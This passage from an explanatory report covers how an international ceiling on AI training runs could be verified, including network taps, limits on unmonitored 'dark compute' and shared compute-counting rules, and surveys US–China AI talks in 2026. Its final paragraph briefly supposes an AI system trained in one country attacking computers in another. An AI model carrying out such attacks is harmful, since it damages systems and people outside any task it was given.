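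One way to check compliance is with a network tap, a device that monitors the data passing between chips. Training a model produces different traffic from serving customers, so a tap could help inspectors tell the two apart without seeing the model itself. The taps would have to protect customers' privacy and resist tampering by the country that hosts them. Governments would also have to limit "dark compute", meaning chips outside the monitoring system.

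The two countries would need to agree on who inspects, and probably give inspectors more access than a domestic auditor would have. The group warns that if the countries wanted to stop before the tools were ready, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. A high ceiling would be less disruptive because most chips could keep working, but inspectors would have to tell permitted work from a forbidden run.

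They would also need a common way of counting. The company in the example above could train its model lawfully in a country that used the Frontier Model Forum's rules, but a country that used the European Commission's rules would consider the same training run a violation. Even under identical rules, honest estimates can differby a factor of two. An agreement would need a procedure for settling such disputes before one side used them as a reason to leave.

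### The state of US and Chinese talks

The US and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but not about anything as demanding as a ceiling on training runs. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they would meet for the dialogue by November.

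ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements on their AI dialogue. The two are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council uses "AI". In both, the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on training runs or any form of inspection.

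According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen, to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

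The incident channel could help if an AI system trained in one country attacked computers in the other, but it would carry only what each government chose to report. Sharing test methods might be a better start towards a ceiling, because both countries would learn to judge models in the same way. They could also agree on a common definition of training compute without revealing a model or admitting an inspector.
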